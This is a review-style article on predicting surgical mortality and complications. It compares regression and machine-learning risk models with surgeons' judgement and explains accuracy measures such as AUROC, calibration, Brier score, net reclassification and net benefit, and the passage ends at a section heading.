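# Combining machine-learning outcome predictions with clinicians' judgement in surgery

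## The surgical risk estimate and how its accuracy is measured

A surgical risk estimate is a probability, stated before an operation, that a patient will die or have a complication within a set period afterwards. It can come from an outcome prediction model, which is a formula or algorithm that turns patient data into a probability, or from clinical judgement, which is a surgeon's or anaesthetist's own estimate. Models range from short regression formulas to machine-learning systems that analyse whole electrocardiograms. Because models and clinicians use partly different facts about the patient, an estimate that combines both may be more accurate than either alone. Whether combining them helps depends on the patients, the method of combination and, to a surprising degree, the measure of accuracy.

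### Outcomes and uses

Most models predict death, usually within 30 days of surgery. Death is easier to define than a complication, but the details of the definition still matter. Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, followed 22,631 patients who had inpatient surgery in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand during one week of 2017. They counted only deaths in hospital within 30 days, so a patient who went home and died on day 20 would be missed. They recorded 317 deaths in hospital (1.4%). The rate varies widely by operation. For emergency laparotomy, in which surgeons urgently open the abdomen (for example, to treat a perforated bowel), NELA's *Tenth Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2025) gives a 30-day mortality of 8.1% in England and Wales.

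Complications are more common. Wong and colleagues put major ones at around 15% of operations. Some models predict whether a patient will have any complication at all, combining events of very different severity. Others predict a specific one, such as acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes the American College of Surgeons risk calculator, which gives separate probabilities for several complications, including pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and kidney failure. A forecaster who predicts one of these outcomes well may not predict another well.

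The estimate informs the decision whether to operate and the conversation in which the patient consents. Wong and colleagues note that UK law requires an individual assessment of risk. The estimate also helps determine who gets a critical care bed after surgery. Because these beds are scarce, patients who need one are more likely to have their surgery cancelled at the last minute, so an estimate that is too high can do harm, as can one that is too low. In the NELA audit, 77.6% of high-risk patients went straight to critical care and 16.5% went to an ordinary ward. Of those sent to a ward, 4.3% died in hospital.

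### Predicting an outcome and deciding what to do

A surgical risk score estimates only the risk with surgery. A good decision also requires the risk without surgery and some idea of how the patient values the possible results. A 30% risk of death may therefore be a reason to book a critical care bed, or a reason not to operate, or neither if the patient will certainly die without the operation and wants to take the chance.

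NELA's *2026 Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2026) shows that teams sometimes decide against surgery even when a patient's predicted risk of death is below 50%. It covers 943 patients for whom the team decided against surgery, most of them with a perforated bowel or a bowel that had lost its blood supply. Their median predicted risk of death with surgery was 41.0%. A high risk score was one of the recorded reasons in 52.0% of cases. Teams cited multiple illnesses (67.1%) and frailty (57.3%) more often, and in 10.2% the patient declined.

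Of these patients, 80.2% died within 30 days. Comparing this figure with the 41.0% does not show how many of them surgery would have saved, because the teams had singled these patients out, often for reasons that the score does not capture, and nobody observed how they would have fared with surgery.

Patients with the same prediction may also reasonably choose differently. *Beyond high-risk*, an analysis of the sickest people in the laparotomy audit, found that 90-day survival fell from 43% among those with a predicted risk of 50–59% to 17% among those at 80% or more. Some people would accept surgery with a 17% chance of survival, while others would refuse it even at 43% if they were likely to depend on others for months afterwards.

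The label "high risk" is used more to guide action than to predict outcomes. NELA applies it to anyone who has a score of 5% or more, is frail, is judged by the team to be at high risk on other grounds, or has had no formal risk assessment.

### Two sources, two ways of combining them

A model produces the same number every time it receives the same data. The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), which appears throughout this literature, is a regression formula that uses six inputs, all available before the operation, to estimate the percentage risk of death within 30 days.

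Clinicians usually estimate risk without such a tool. Wong and colleagues asked each team to place its patient's 30-day risk in one of six bands, from under 1% to over 50%, and to say how it had made the estimate. In 78.9% of cases, the team had relied only on clinical judgement, a standard grading of the patient's general health, or both.

One way to combine clinical judgement with a risk model is to give the model the clinician's estimate as an input. Wong and colleagues fitted a regression that calculates the final estimate from two inputs, the team's risk band and the SORT percentage, with the weight of each estimated from the data.

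The other way is to show the model's estimate to the clinician, who makes the final estimate and may follow the model, move part of the way towards it or ignore it. Something similar already happens in practice, as teams in the same study had consulted a risk tool in about a fifth of cases before they recorded a band. Both methods produce a hybrid prediction, and researchers call it complementarity when this prediction is more accurate than either the clinician or the model alone.

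### Discrimination and calibration

A claim that one prediction is "more accurate" than another needs to specify the kind of accuracy. One kind is discrimination, which is how well predictions rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the concordance statistic, or C-statistic. If the outcome is death, every patient who died is paired with every patient who survived, and the C-statistic is the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0.

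Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual death rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should die. A forecaster can rank patients well and still get their risks badly wrong. In an example with six invented patients, forecaster B doubles every risk that forecaster A gives, so both rank the patients in the same order.

| Patient | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
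|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | survived | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | survived | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | survived | 8% | 16% |
| 4 | survived | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | died | 30% | 60% |
| 6 | survived | 40% | 80% |
| Deaths expected (sum of risks) | 1 observed | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| AUROC | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | | 0.114 | 0.154 |

One patient died and five survived, which makes five pairs. In four of them, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, so the AUROC is 4/5 = 0.80 for both forecasters. Doubling the risks does not change their order, and the AUROC depends only on the order. But B predicts twice as many deaths as occurred. If the hospital books a critical care bed for every patient with a predicted risk of 5% or more, it will book four beds using A's figures and six using B's.

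Risk scores used in practice can overestimate or underestimate risk. Bedford and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, became less accurate as patients and practice changed, until predicted mortality was more than double the observed rate and its developers had to revise it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91, which most readers would call excellent, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

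A model's average predicted risk can be correct even when its predictions are wrong at both ends of the risk range. Some models give predictions that are too extreme, for instance close to 100% for a group in which 75% have the outcome and close to 0% for a group in which 25% do. Statisticians therefore prefer a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risk across the whole range. Early guidance recommended at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome for this, and comparing the calibration of two models often requires more.

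Clinicians' estimates raise two extra difficulties. First, Wong and colleagues had the estimates only as risk bands, so they converted each band to its midpoint: 0.5% for "under 1%", and roughly 30% for "10.1% to 50%". If teams thought most patients in that wide band had a 15% risk, the midpoint would make the teams look more pessimistic than they were. Second, predictions change care. A team that thinks a patient is in danger may book a critical care bed, the patient may survive because of it, and the estimate will then look too high. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it is one reason to be cautious about their finding that clinicians overpredicted risk, as did all three models they tested.

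Studies often omit calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, reports that it is the measure most commonly missing from evaluations of machine-learning prediction models across medicine.

### The Brier score and net reclassification improvement

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average, over all patients, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so a lower score is better. Patient 5 in the table contributes (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 to A's total and (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 to B's, so B does better on the one death. But B does much worse on patient 6 and ends with the worse score.

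A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how common the outcome is. Giving all six patients the same risk of one in six would score 0.139, which is better than B's score, even though that forecast cannot distinguish between patients. Where 1.4% of patients die, giving everyone a risk of 1.4% scores 0.014, which looks excellent although the forecast is equally uninformative. The scaled Brier score corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the score from giving everyone the average risk, so 0 means no better than that forecast and 1 means perfect. Neither version accounts for how harmful different mistakes are, and *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes that objection in its title.

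Net reclassification improvement (NRI) compares two sets of predictions for the same patients. One counts whose risk moves up and whose moves down on switching from the old predictions to the new:

NRI = (deaths moved up − deaths moved down) / all deaths + (survivors moved down − survivors moved up) / all survivors

The category version counts moves between fixed risk bands. The continuous version counts any change, so a shift from 1.0% to 1.1% weighs as much as one from 1% to 40%.

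Wong and colleagues report a continuous NRI of 0.130 for their combined model against clinical judgement alone. They describe the measure as the proportion of patients whose predictions improve minus the proportion whose predictions worsen, but the formula calculates this difference separately for patients who died and patients who survived, then adds the two results. The total can therefore range from −2 to +2. Because the comparison included 188 deaths and 17,657 survivors, improving the prediction for one patient who died counts as much as improving it for 94 survivors. An NRI of 0.130 therefore does not mean that 13% of patients got a better estimate.

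The sum can also hide large, opposing changes in the two groups. *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model*, a Swiss study of hospital readmissions, compared two models with a third and found an NRI of about 0.04 for each. One model made small gains in both groups. The other improved the classification of patients who were readmitted by a net 72% and worsened that of everybody else by 67%, which is roughly what happens when a model raises nearly everyone's predicted risk.

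Van Calster and colleagues go further and call the NRI invalid because it is not a "proper" measure. A measure is proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the true probabilities. On the NRI, a wrong model can score better than the right one. The measure is still common in the surgical literature, but a claim that rests on it alone deserves little weight.

### Net benefit

None of these measures shows whether acting on the predictions would do any good. Net benefit comes closer because it starts from a decision threshold, the lowest risk that would justify acting. Van Calster and colleagues say this threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, by weighing the harms of each kind of mistake, and never by searching the data for the cut-off that makes the model look best. A threshold of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, so anyone who adopts it accepts up to 19 unnecessary interventions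 for each necessary one.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 patients will die, and that the hospital reserves a critical care bed for anyone whose predicted risk is 5% or more. The model flags 150 patients, of whom 30 die (true positives) and 120 survive (false positives). Then:

net benefit = 30/1,000 − 120/1,000 × (0.05/0.95) = 0.030 − 0.006 ≈ 0.024

Net benefit is measured in true positives. As Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a value of 0.024 is equivalent to correctly identifying 24 patients who would die in every 1,000, with no false alarms. This can be compared with two policies that need no model. Reserving no beds scores 0. Reserving a bed for everyone scores 0.040 − 0.960 × (0.05/0.95), or about −0.011, which is worse than reserving none.

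Doubling every risk, as forecaster B did, leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the 5% rule then flags every patient whose original risk was 2.5% or more. If this adds 250 patients, of whom 8 die, the hospital flags 38 of the 40 patients who die instead of 30. It also has 362 false positives, and net benefit drops to 0.019.

The calculation assumes that a bed helps the patients who need one, and the choice of threshold implies how much. It does not count lives saved. Because reasonable people will disagree about the threshold, a decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of them. In Britain, the Royal College of Surgeons has lowered the predicted mortality at which it calls patients high-risk from 10% to 5%. On this reading, that means accepting 19 unnecessary beds, rather than 9, to avoid missing one patient who needs one. *External validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)*,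 a study of abdominal surgery in private hospitals, found that the lower threshold would add intensive care admissions for only about 0.45% of patients, but 16 patients below it still died.

### Why a high AUROC misleads when deaths are rare

At the death rate that Wong and colleagues observed, 14 of 1,000 patients would die. A model with an AUROC of about 0.90 might, at some threshold, flag 11 of those 14 patients along with 15% of the 986 survivors, or 148 people. Only 7% of the 159 flagged patients would die, so an AUROC of 0.90 does not mean that nine in ten warnings are correct.

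Van Calster and colleagues seem to be right that the AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, whether deaths are rare or common, although some statisticians conclude that it is defective for rare outcomes. Using it to measure anything other than ranking is a mistake. Van Calster and colleagues say there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients who did and did not have the outcome.

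The mix of patients does change the AUROC. Most people who have surgery are at very low risk, and it is easy to rank a fit 40-year-old below a patient in septic shock. When Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis in 12,985 patients at higher risk, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.88 for SORT and from 0.89 to 0.85 for clinical judgement. Estimates of the AUROC are also less precise when there are few deaths. The clinicians' AUROC in the main analysis was based on 188 deaths among 17,845 patients, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.91 includes SORT's value of 0.90.

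## How models estimate surgical risk, and what they miss

Researchers build an outcome prediction model from records of past operations with known outcomes. They choose which information to use as inputs, fit a formula or algorithm that links those inputs to the outcome, and test it on patients whose records they held back. The finished model can use only information that someone recorded and the researchers chose, and some of that information is clinicians' opinion.

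### SORT: a sum of fixed weights

SORT is the simplest of the widely used models. Its developers used some of the records of 16,788 UK patients to fit the model and others to test it. It uses logistic regression, which gives each risk factor a fixed weight. The six inputs are the operation's urgency, its severity, whether it is chest, gastrointestinal or vascular surgery, the patient's age, any cancer in the past five years, and ASA class. ASA class is the American Society of Anesthesiologists' grading of general health, from I for a healthy person to V for someone who will probably die without the operation.

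*Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality* (Semenas, Helleberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the full equation. An invented patient, for example, is 70 years old, in ASA class III, and about to have a large planned operation for bowel cancer.

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −7.366 |
| ASA class III | +1.411 |
| Cancer | +0.667 |
| Age 65–79 | +0.777 |
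| Gastrointestinal surgery | +0.712 |
| Highest severity category | +0.381 |
| Planned operation | 0 |
| Total | −3.418 |

The total is the natural logarithm of the odds of death. The odds are therefore e^−3.418, or about 0.033, and the probability is 0.033/1.033, or 3.2%. If the same operation were urgent, the total would rise by 1.657 and the predicted risk would be 14.7%.

Because the weights are fixed, ASA class III multiplies the predicted odds of death by about four compared with class I or II, whether the patient is 40 or 85. Anything outside the six inputs, such as poor kidney function or frailty, affects the estimate only if it led the anaesthetist to choose a higher ASA class.

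### POTTER: questions that depend on earlier answers

*Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (2018) disputes the assumption that risk factors simply add up. It introduces POTTER (Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk), a calculator that clinicians can use on a smartphone to predict death, overall complications and 18 specific complications. Its developers trained it on emergency operations from 2007 to 2013 in the American College of Surgeons' registry, covering about 400,000 patients according to *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*.

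POTTER uses decision trees. The clinician answers one question at a time, and *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* explains that each answer determines the next question. In a hypothetical tree, the first question might be whether the patient has septic shock. If the answer is yes, the next question might be about kidney function, and if no, about age. Age could then matter a great deal on one branch and never come up on the other, which a single fixed weight for age cannot capture. The predicted risk is the death rate among past patients with the same answers.

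In principle, a clinician can follow the path through a tree and see why an estimate is high. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* argues that the trees, with dozens of levels and hundreds of decision points, are too large to take in. The trees are also less accurate than random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. Maurer, Chetlur and colleagues (2023) found that POTTER predicted death less well in the very old, with a C-statistic of 0.84 at ages 65 to 74 but 0.71 at 85 and over. Part of this drop may reflect a narrower mix of patients, as with SORT's lower AUROC in high-risk patients.

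### MySurgeryRisk: inputs straight from the health record

Someone has to enter the data for SORT and POTTER, but MySurgeryRisk, from the University of Florida, takes its inputs automatically from the electronic health record. According to *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications*, the original version used 285 variables from 51,457 patients. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 99 inputs, developed on 508,097 hospital stays for major surgery at 14 institutions.

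To clean the raw records, Ren and colleagues removed the highest and lowest 1% of values, filled gaps in numerical data with the median, and treated a missing category as a category of its own. They replaced each procedure code with a number that reflects how often the complication had followed that procedure. They then trained XGBoost, an algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its raw output may not match real event rates, so they rescaled it using a separate tenth of the stays. They kept the most recent fifth of the stays for testing.

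In that test, the AUROC for death in hospital was 0.95. At the developers' cut-off, the model flagged 91% of the patients who died, but only 4% of flagged patients died. Calibration was good up to a predicted risk of about 40%. Above 50%, the model predicted more deaths than occurred. Ren and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have recognised the danger and prevented some deaths. The difference may equally be ordinary miscalibration, and the records do not show which explanation is correct.

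### The American College of Surgeons calculator

In design sessions with Ren and colleagues, clinicians named the American College of Surgeons calculator as the tool they used most. The College's *About the ACS Risk Calculator* lists the calculator's inputs as the code of the planned procedure and 20 facts about the patient, including ASA class. The calculator predicts 19 outcomes within 30 days. The first version, from 2013, drew on data from 1.4 million patients. Cohen, Liu and colleagues later used 5,020,713 records in *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator*.

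The ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator began as a set of regression formulas. Its developers later enhanced it with machine learning, according to *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* (Rohatgi and Mathur, 2026). Its parameters were last updated in April 2026 (American College of Surgeons, *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*).

A new algorithm can combine the same facts about a patient more flexibly, but it adds no new ones. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (Nishino, Mase and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression with two machine-learning algorithms, using the same 36 preoperative inputs for each. All three predicted major complications with an AUROC between 0.784 and 0.791. When seven inputs from the operation and the first six hours afterwards were added, the range rose to 0.810–0.817. In this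 study, the extra information improved prediction more than a more complex algorithm did, but it came too late to inform the decision to operate.

### Accuracy outside the hospital that built the model

Internal validation means testing a model on held-back patients from the same hospital. It can reveal that a model has memorised its training data, but not how the model would perform where doctors code diagnoses differently or operate on different kinds of patients. To learn that, researchers need external validation, in which they test the unchanged model at other hospitals.

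Few machine-learning models for surgery have been externally validated. *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine* (Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues, 2024), a review of 103 studies, reports in its abstract that 75% of the tools had validation at a single centre and only 13% had external validation. The body of the review counts 12, 13 or 14 studies with external validation in different places and lists 73 studies (71%) as single-centre, but these discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion.

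Arina and colleagues' review, whose search ended in August 2023, excluded tools that use only logistic regression, so the 13% does not describe models like SORT. They rated 90% of the studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias, which makes it hard to accept their finding that machine learning beat the comparison method by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 in AUROC and accuracy. Only three of the studies compared a model with clinicians' own assessments.

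A model trained on a very large dataset still needs outside testing. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Identify Patients*, Mahajan, Esper and colleagues (2023) used records of 1,477,561 patients from their own health system in Pittsburgh. Their model predicted death with an AUROC of 0.946 in the test set and 0.956 in later patients. MedTech Dive reports that it outperformed the College calculator, with an AUROC of 0.945 against 0.897. But that comparison took place in Pittsburgh, where the model had the advantage of training on the same health system's records.

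The new version of MySurgeryRisk covers 14 institutions, but it has not been externally validated, because the training and test patients came from the same network. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of limitations, although their discussion says that the multicentre data provide external validation. The American College of Surgeons (2023) cites a validation of POTTER that used 2014 data from the same registry as the training data, which came from earlier years. The College's *Surgeon Discusses Validation of POTTER in Emergency Laparotomy* (2025) announces a further prospective validation at two hospitals.

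SORT has had more outside tests, and it has been better at ranking patients by risk than at predicting the percentage who die. Semenas and colleagues applied it to 17,965 patients at four Swedish hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.91, although this fell to 0.79 in a high-risk subgroup. The average predicted risk was 1.2%, while 1.6% of patients died. They call the calibration good because predicted and observed risks stayed close across the whole range, but this seems a little generous when SORT predicted about a quarter fewer deaths than occurred. In New Zealand, SORT greatly overestimated risk, so researchers there built a new model. Semenas and colleagues give the large share of healthy patients and smaller operations in the New Zealand data as a possible reason, but doubt that it explains the whole error. *Validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) and SORT v2* reports that SORT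 underestimated deaths in most subgroups of patients having pancreatic cancer surgery.

Even using the same formula in another country requires decisions about how to code its inputs. Swedish procedure codes do not match British ones, so Semenas and colleagues had to find a British equivalent for each operation to grade its severity. The Swedish hospitals also defined urgency in different ways, so they classed all unplanned operations as "urgent". When they tried the lower weight for "expedited" operations instead, the AUROC was still 0.91, but SORT underestimated deaths by more.

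Nishino and colleagues tested their models on each of three Japanese hospitals in turn, after training them on the other two. Calibration varied between hospitals, and predictions made with the fuller set of inputs were on average too high and too extreme. All three hospitals belong to the same medical school, so errors might be larger at hospitals with less in common. Nishino and colleagues conclude that a hospital should recalibrate such a model on its own patients before using it.

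### Calibration drift

A model can also become less accurate over time within the same hospital, because it was fitted to data from earlier patients and treatments. If surgery becomes safer, or surgeons start to operate on frailer people, its predicted risks stop matching actual death rates. Statisticians call this calibration drift. The heart surgery score EuroSCORE is the standard example, but Bedford and colleagues report that SORT has also drifted towards overestimating risk.

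Suppose better care halves the odds of death for every patient. In SORT's equation, this amounts to subtracting 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, from the starting value. The 70-year-old with bowel cancer would then have a risk of 1.6%, but a hospital that kept the old equation would still quote 3.2%. The AUROC would stay the same, so checking it would not reveal the error.

If care has improved about equally for all patients, a model's developers need only re-estimate its starting value from recent patients. They may have to refit every weight if care has improved more for some patients than for others.

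Drift can also be sudden. In the data for MySurgeryRisk, the share of surgical stays that led to intensive care rose from 8% in the training period to 10% in the test period. Ren and colleagues attribute the change largely to the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals prioritized the most urgent operations. They plan to retrain the model every year and leave it unchanged in between.

### Clinical judgement inside the inputs

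SORT depends heavily on the anaesthetist's opinion, even though it looks like an objective formula. The 70-year-old's predicted risk is 0.8% if the anaesthetist assigns ASA class II, 3.2% for class III and 8.0% for class IV. Bedford and colleagues note that clinicians often disagree about the class. ASA class is still informative, with an AUROC of 0.86 on its own in the Swedish study, compared with 0.91 for the full SORT model. Wong and colleagues made judgement an explicit input by adding the team's own risk estimate to SORT.

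Other inputs depend on judgement too, though less obviously. Surgeons decide how urgent an operation is, and they choose the procedure partly based on what they think the patient can withstand. The College calculator has also let surgeons raise its estimate.

In the new MySurgeryRisk models, the clinician's specialty was the second most important input after the procedure. When Ren and colleagues added the surgeon's identity, it became the most important input for kidney injury and the second most important for most other outcomes, yet accuracy hardly changed. They interpret this importance as evidence that surgeons' skill and experience affect recovery. But surgeons who accept the hardest cases will have more complications, so a surgeon's identity may partly reflect which patients colleagues refer to them.

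Missing data can help models predict surgical risk. In *Use of Machine Learning to Develop and Evaluate Models*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2021) analysed 111,888 operations at one medical centre and gave their models a marker for each missing value. This predicted pneumonia better than the other methods they tried for handling missing values. One likely reason is that clinicians order fewer tests for patients who seem well, so a missing result is weak evidence of lower risk.

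Clinicians' judgement can also affect which outcomes are recorded. Nishino and colleagues counted a patient as having an infection if they received non-preventive antibiotics for at least 72 hours after surgery, so their models partly predict what doctors will prescribe. Xue and colleagues could study delirium only in the 12,919 patients whom staff had screened for it. More than half of these patients had delirium, so a model trained on them may not suit the many patients who were not screened.

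### Do models only repeat what clinicians already suspect?

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) ask whether prediction models add anything to what clinicians already suspected and acted on. They separate data generated by clinicians' decisions, such as an order for an unusual test, from measurements of the patient, such as the test result. In one of their examples, patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual time had worse three-year survival than patients with an abnormal count. The clinician's decision to order the test was apparently more informative than the result.

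To find out how much clinicians' decisions can predict, researchers trained neural networks on billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The data covered all kinds of inpatients, not only surgical ones. The billing records listed the tests, drugs and services each patient had received by the end of the first day, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The networks had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records. The figures were 0.82 against 0.86 for long stays, and 0.71 against 0.77 for readmission.

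Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders. They want a model to beat the billing-data figures before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients. Otherwise it could mislead in a predictable way. For example, a doctor might suspect a dangerous condition, order a test and rule the condition out when the result is normal, but the model could still assign a high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

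This evidence is limited. The full-record model used data from different patients, at two hospitals, so its comparison with the networks is rough. The gap in predicting death is also not small, since the networks ranked about 11 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly and the full-record model about 5. A bill for a drug reflects the patient's illness as well as the doctor's opinion of it. Still, the result shows that a high AUROC does not establish that a clinician would learn anything new from the model.

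*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing models for this problem. The paper distinguishes it from data leakage, in which a model uses information from after the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code. If a worried doctor orders a scan at noon and the model makes its prediction at one o'clock, the order is legitimate data and passes the usual checks. But the model's accuracy then depends on the doctor already being worried. It may be much less accurate at eleven o'clock, or in a hospital where doctors order fewer scans.

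Yang and colleagues' main figures concern sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For an early version of a commercial sepsis model, the AUROC was 0.62 when evaluators used all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. In a similar test, the AUROC of an updated version fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Models therefore seem to differ a good deal in how much they depend on clinicians' suspicions. Yang and colleagues warn that such a drop does not measure the contribution of judgement exactly, because excluding some predictions changes the mix of patients.

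One recommendation is that developers state when clinicians will use a model and test it with only the information available at that stage. This is easiest to do for models used after surgery, when staff are watching for complications that nobody has yet noticed. Before a planned operation, a surgeon has already examined the patient and judged surgery worthwhile, so a model's prediction cannot come before clinical judgement.

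How much a model's estimate tells a clinician depends on whose judgement it contains. An anaesthetist's ASA class may give the surgeon new information. But an anaesthetist who chooses the class and then looks at the SORT estimate, which uses it, is partly seeing their own opinion again as a percentage. If the estimate matches their own view, that should reassure them less than agreement with an independent source would.

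Some inputs depend less on clinicians' opinions. Rohatgi and Mathur describe a deep-learning model that predicts death after surgery from the electrical signal of a preoperative electrocardiogram. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.67 for an established cardiac risk index. Bedford and colleagues object that the researchers tested their own model on patients from outside hospitals but did not test the index on them. Clinicians also still influence this input, because they usually decide who needs an electrocardiogram.

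### Language models and facts outside the record

Health records omit much of what clinicians learn by talking to patients. In Xue and colleagues' data, functional capacity (how much physical effort a patient can manage) was missing for 57.8% of patients, though a clinician can often estimate it roughly by asking how well a patient climbs stairs. Ren and colleagues found that their models were less reliable for patients transferred from other hospitals, probably because details of their earlier care had not reached the new record. The models also performed worse for patients whose body chemistry or vital signs were severely abnormal. In such cases, Ren and colleagues want a model to supplement clinical intuition rather than replace it.

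A single percentage also hides how much information was missing. Bedford and colleagues describe an exception, an emergency laparotomy model called RUNE, which gives each patient a range of possible risks that accounts for missing values as well as statistical imprecision.

Clinical notes contain some of the facts that structured fields leave out, and language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) can process these notes. Bedford and colleagues summarise a study in which a language model predicted surgical outcomes from electronic health records. Its performance was moderate to strong on yes-or-no outcomes, including intensive care admission and death in hospital, but it predicted length of stay less well. Arina and colleagues' review includes an earlier deep-learning system that extracted diagnoses directly from physicians' notes.

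Access to notes should reduce the information that only the clinician has, but these results do not show by how much. If an anaesthetist writes that a patient gets breathless after one flight of stairs, a language model can use a fact that SORT would never receive. If the anaesthetist writes that the patient looks frail and may not survive, the model receives the anaesthetist's own forecast. A prediction based on that note could be very accurate, yet the anaesthetist could learn nothing new from it. To find out whether a language model adds anything, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the estimates of the clinicians who wrote the notes.

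Language models also cannot use information that nobody recorded. Rohatgi and Mathur note that health records capture only a fraction of a patient's course, since most changes in the body happen outside clinics and hospitals. Chatbots that interview patients before surgery might fill some of the gaps, but in one study they cite, patients gave fewer details to a chatbot than to a human. A surgeon who has watched the patient struggle to cross the room, or who expects the operation to be harder than its procedure code suggests, may still have important information that no model was given.

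## How well surgeons predict outcomes by judgement

A surgeon estimates risk from the patient's records, an impression of the patient and an expectation of how the operation will go. Researchers test these estimates much as they test a model, by collecting surgeons' predictions, usually before the operation, and then counting which patients die or have complications. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 such studies covering 33,657 patients. In general, surgeons ranked patients by risk of death fairly well but overestimated how many would die.

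### What goes into the estimate

Yang, Mullan and colleagues describe a surgeon who collects information, gives each piece a weight, and may then adjust the result up or down. A model would use some of the same information. In *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators* (Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues, 2022), 17 surgeons at a large Pittsburgh hospital estimated the risks of 150 patients just before emergency operations. Other things being equal, their estimates of the risk of death were about 17 percentage points higher for patients with sepsis, 20 points higher for those with fluid in the abdomen, and 3 points higher for each extra decade of age. Their estimates were also 7 points lower for patients with high blood pressure, though few surgeons would give that as a reason to expect a better outcome. The analysis shows which facts were associated with higher estimates,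 but not how the surgeons reasoned.

Surgeons also get information from seeing the patient and knowing the hospital. Yang, Mullan and colleagues mention the surgeon's confidence in the theatre team and the "end of bed" impression, which might include how frail the patient looks. *Accuracy of the Surgeons’ Clinical Prediction of Perioperative Complications* (Woodfield, Pettigrew and Plank, 2007) also mentions conditions such as cirrhosis or a recent heart attack, which are serious for the individual but too rare for most models to include.

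Surgeons also try to predict how difficult the operation will be. In Woodfield, Pettigrew and Plank's study of 1,013 abdominal operations, surgeons marked the risk of a major complication on a 100-millimetre line before and after surgery. They raised their estimate for 174 patients, of whom 20.1% had a major complication, compared with 11.0% of the rest. The reasons they gave for changing an estimate were usually technical, for example that the operation had been harder or more extensive than expected. Expected difficulty is therefore useful for predicting outcomes, although it is partly a guess before the operation.

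Pattern recognition is a way of combining facts the surgeon already has. A surgeon may feel that a patient "looks like" others who did badly without being able to say why. This can capture combinations that a formula would miss, but it does not always work well. Woodfield, Pettigrew and Plank cite two small studies in which surgeons' gut feeling before surgery was not significantly associated with complications, while a structured assessment of heart and lung disease, infection and nutrition was. In their own study, the surgeons' overall estimate had a C-statistic of 0.67 for major complications, compared with 0.69 for the patient's age alone.

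A bias changes a surgeon's estimate for reasons unrelated to the patient. A surgeon who raises a risk estimate because last week's patient died, rather than because this patient cannot walk across the room, is showing availability bias. Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes*, also list anchoring on the first information received, overconfidence, and a tendency to credit successes to oneself and blame failures on circumstances. These biases are plausible, but most of the studies recorded only predictions and outcomes, so they cannot show which bias affected the predictions. Two studies of heart surgery also examined surgeons' notes. According to Yang, Mullan and colleagues, surgeons' estimates differed from those of risk tools mostly because they were based on different variables.

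### Ranking patients by risk

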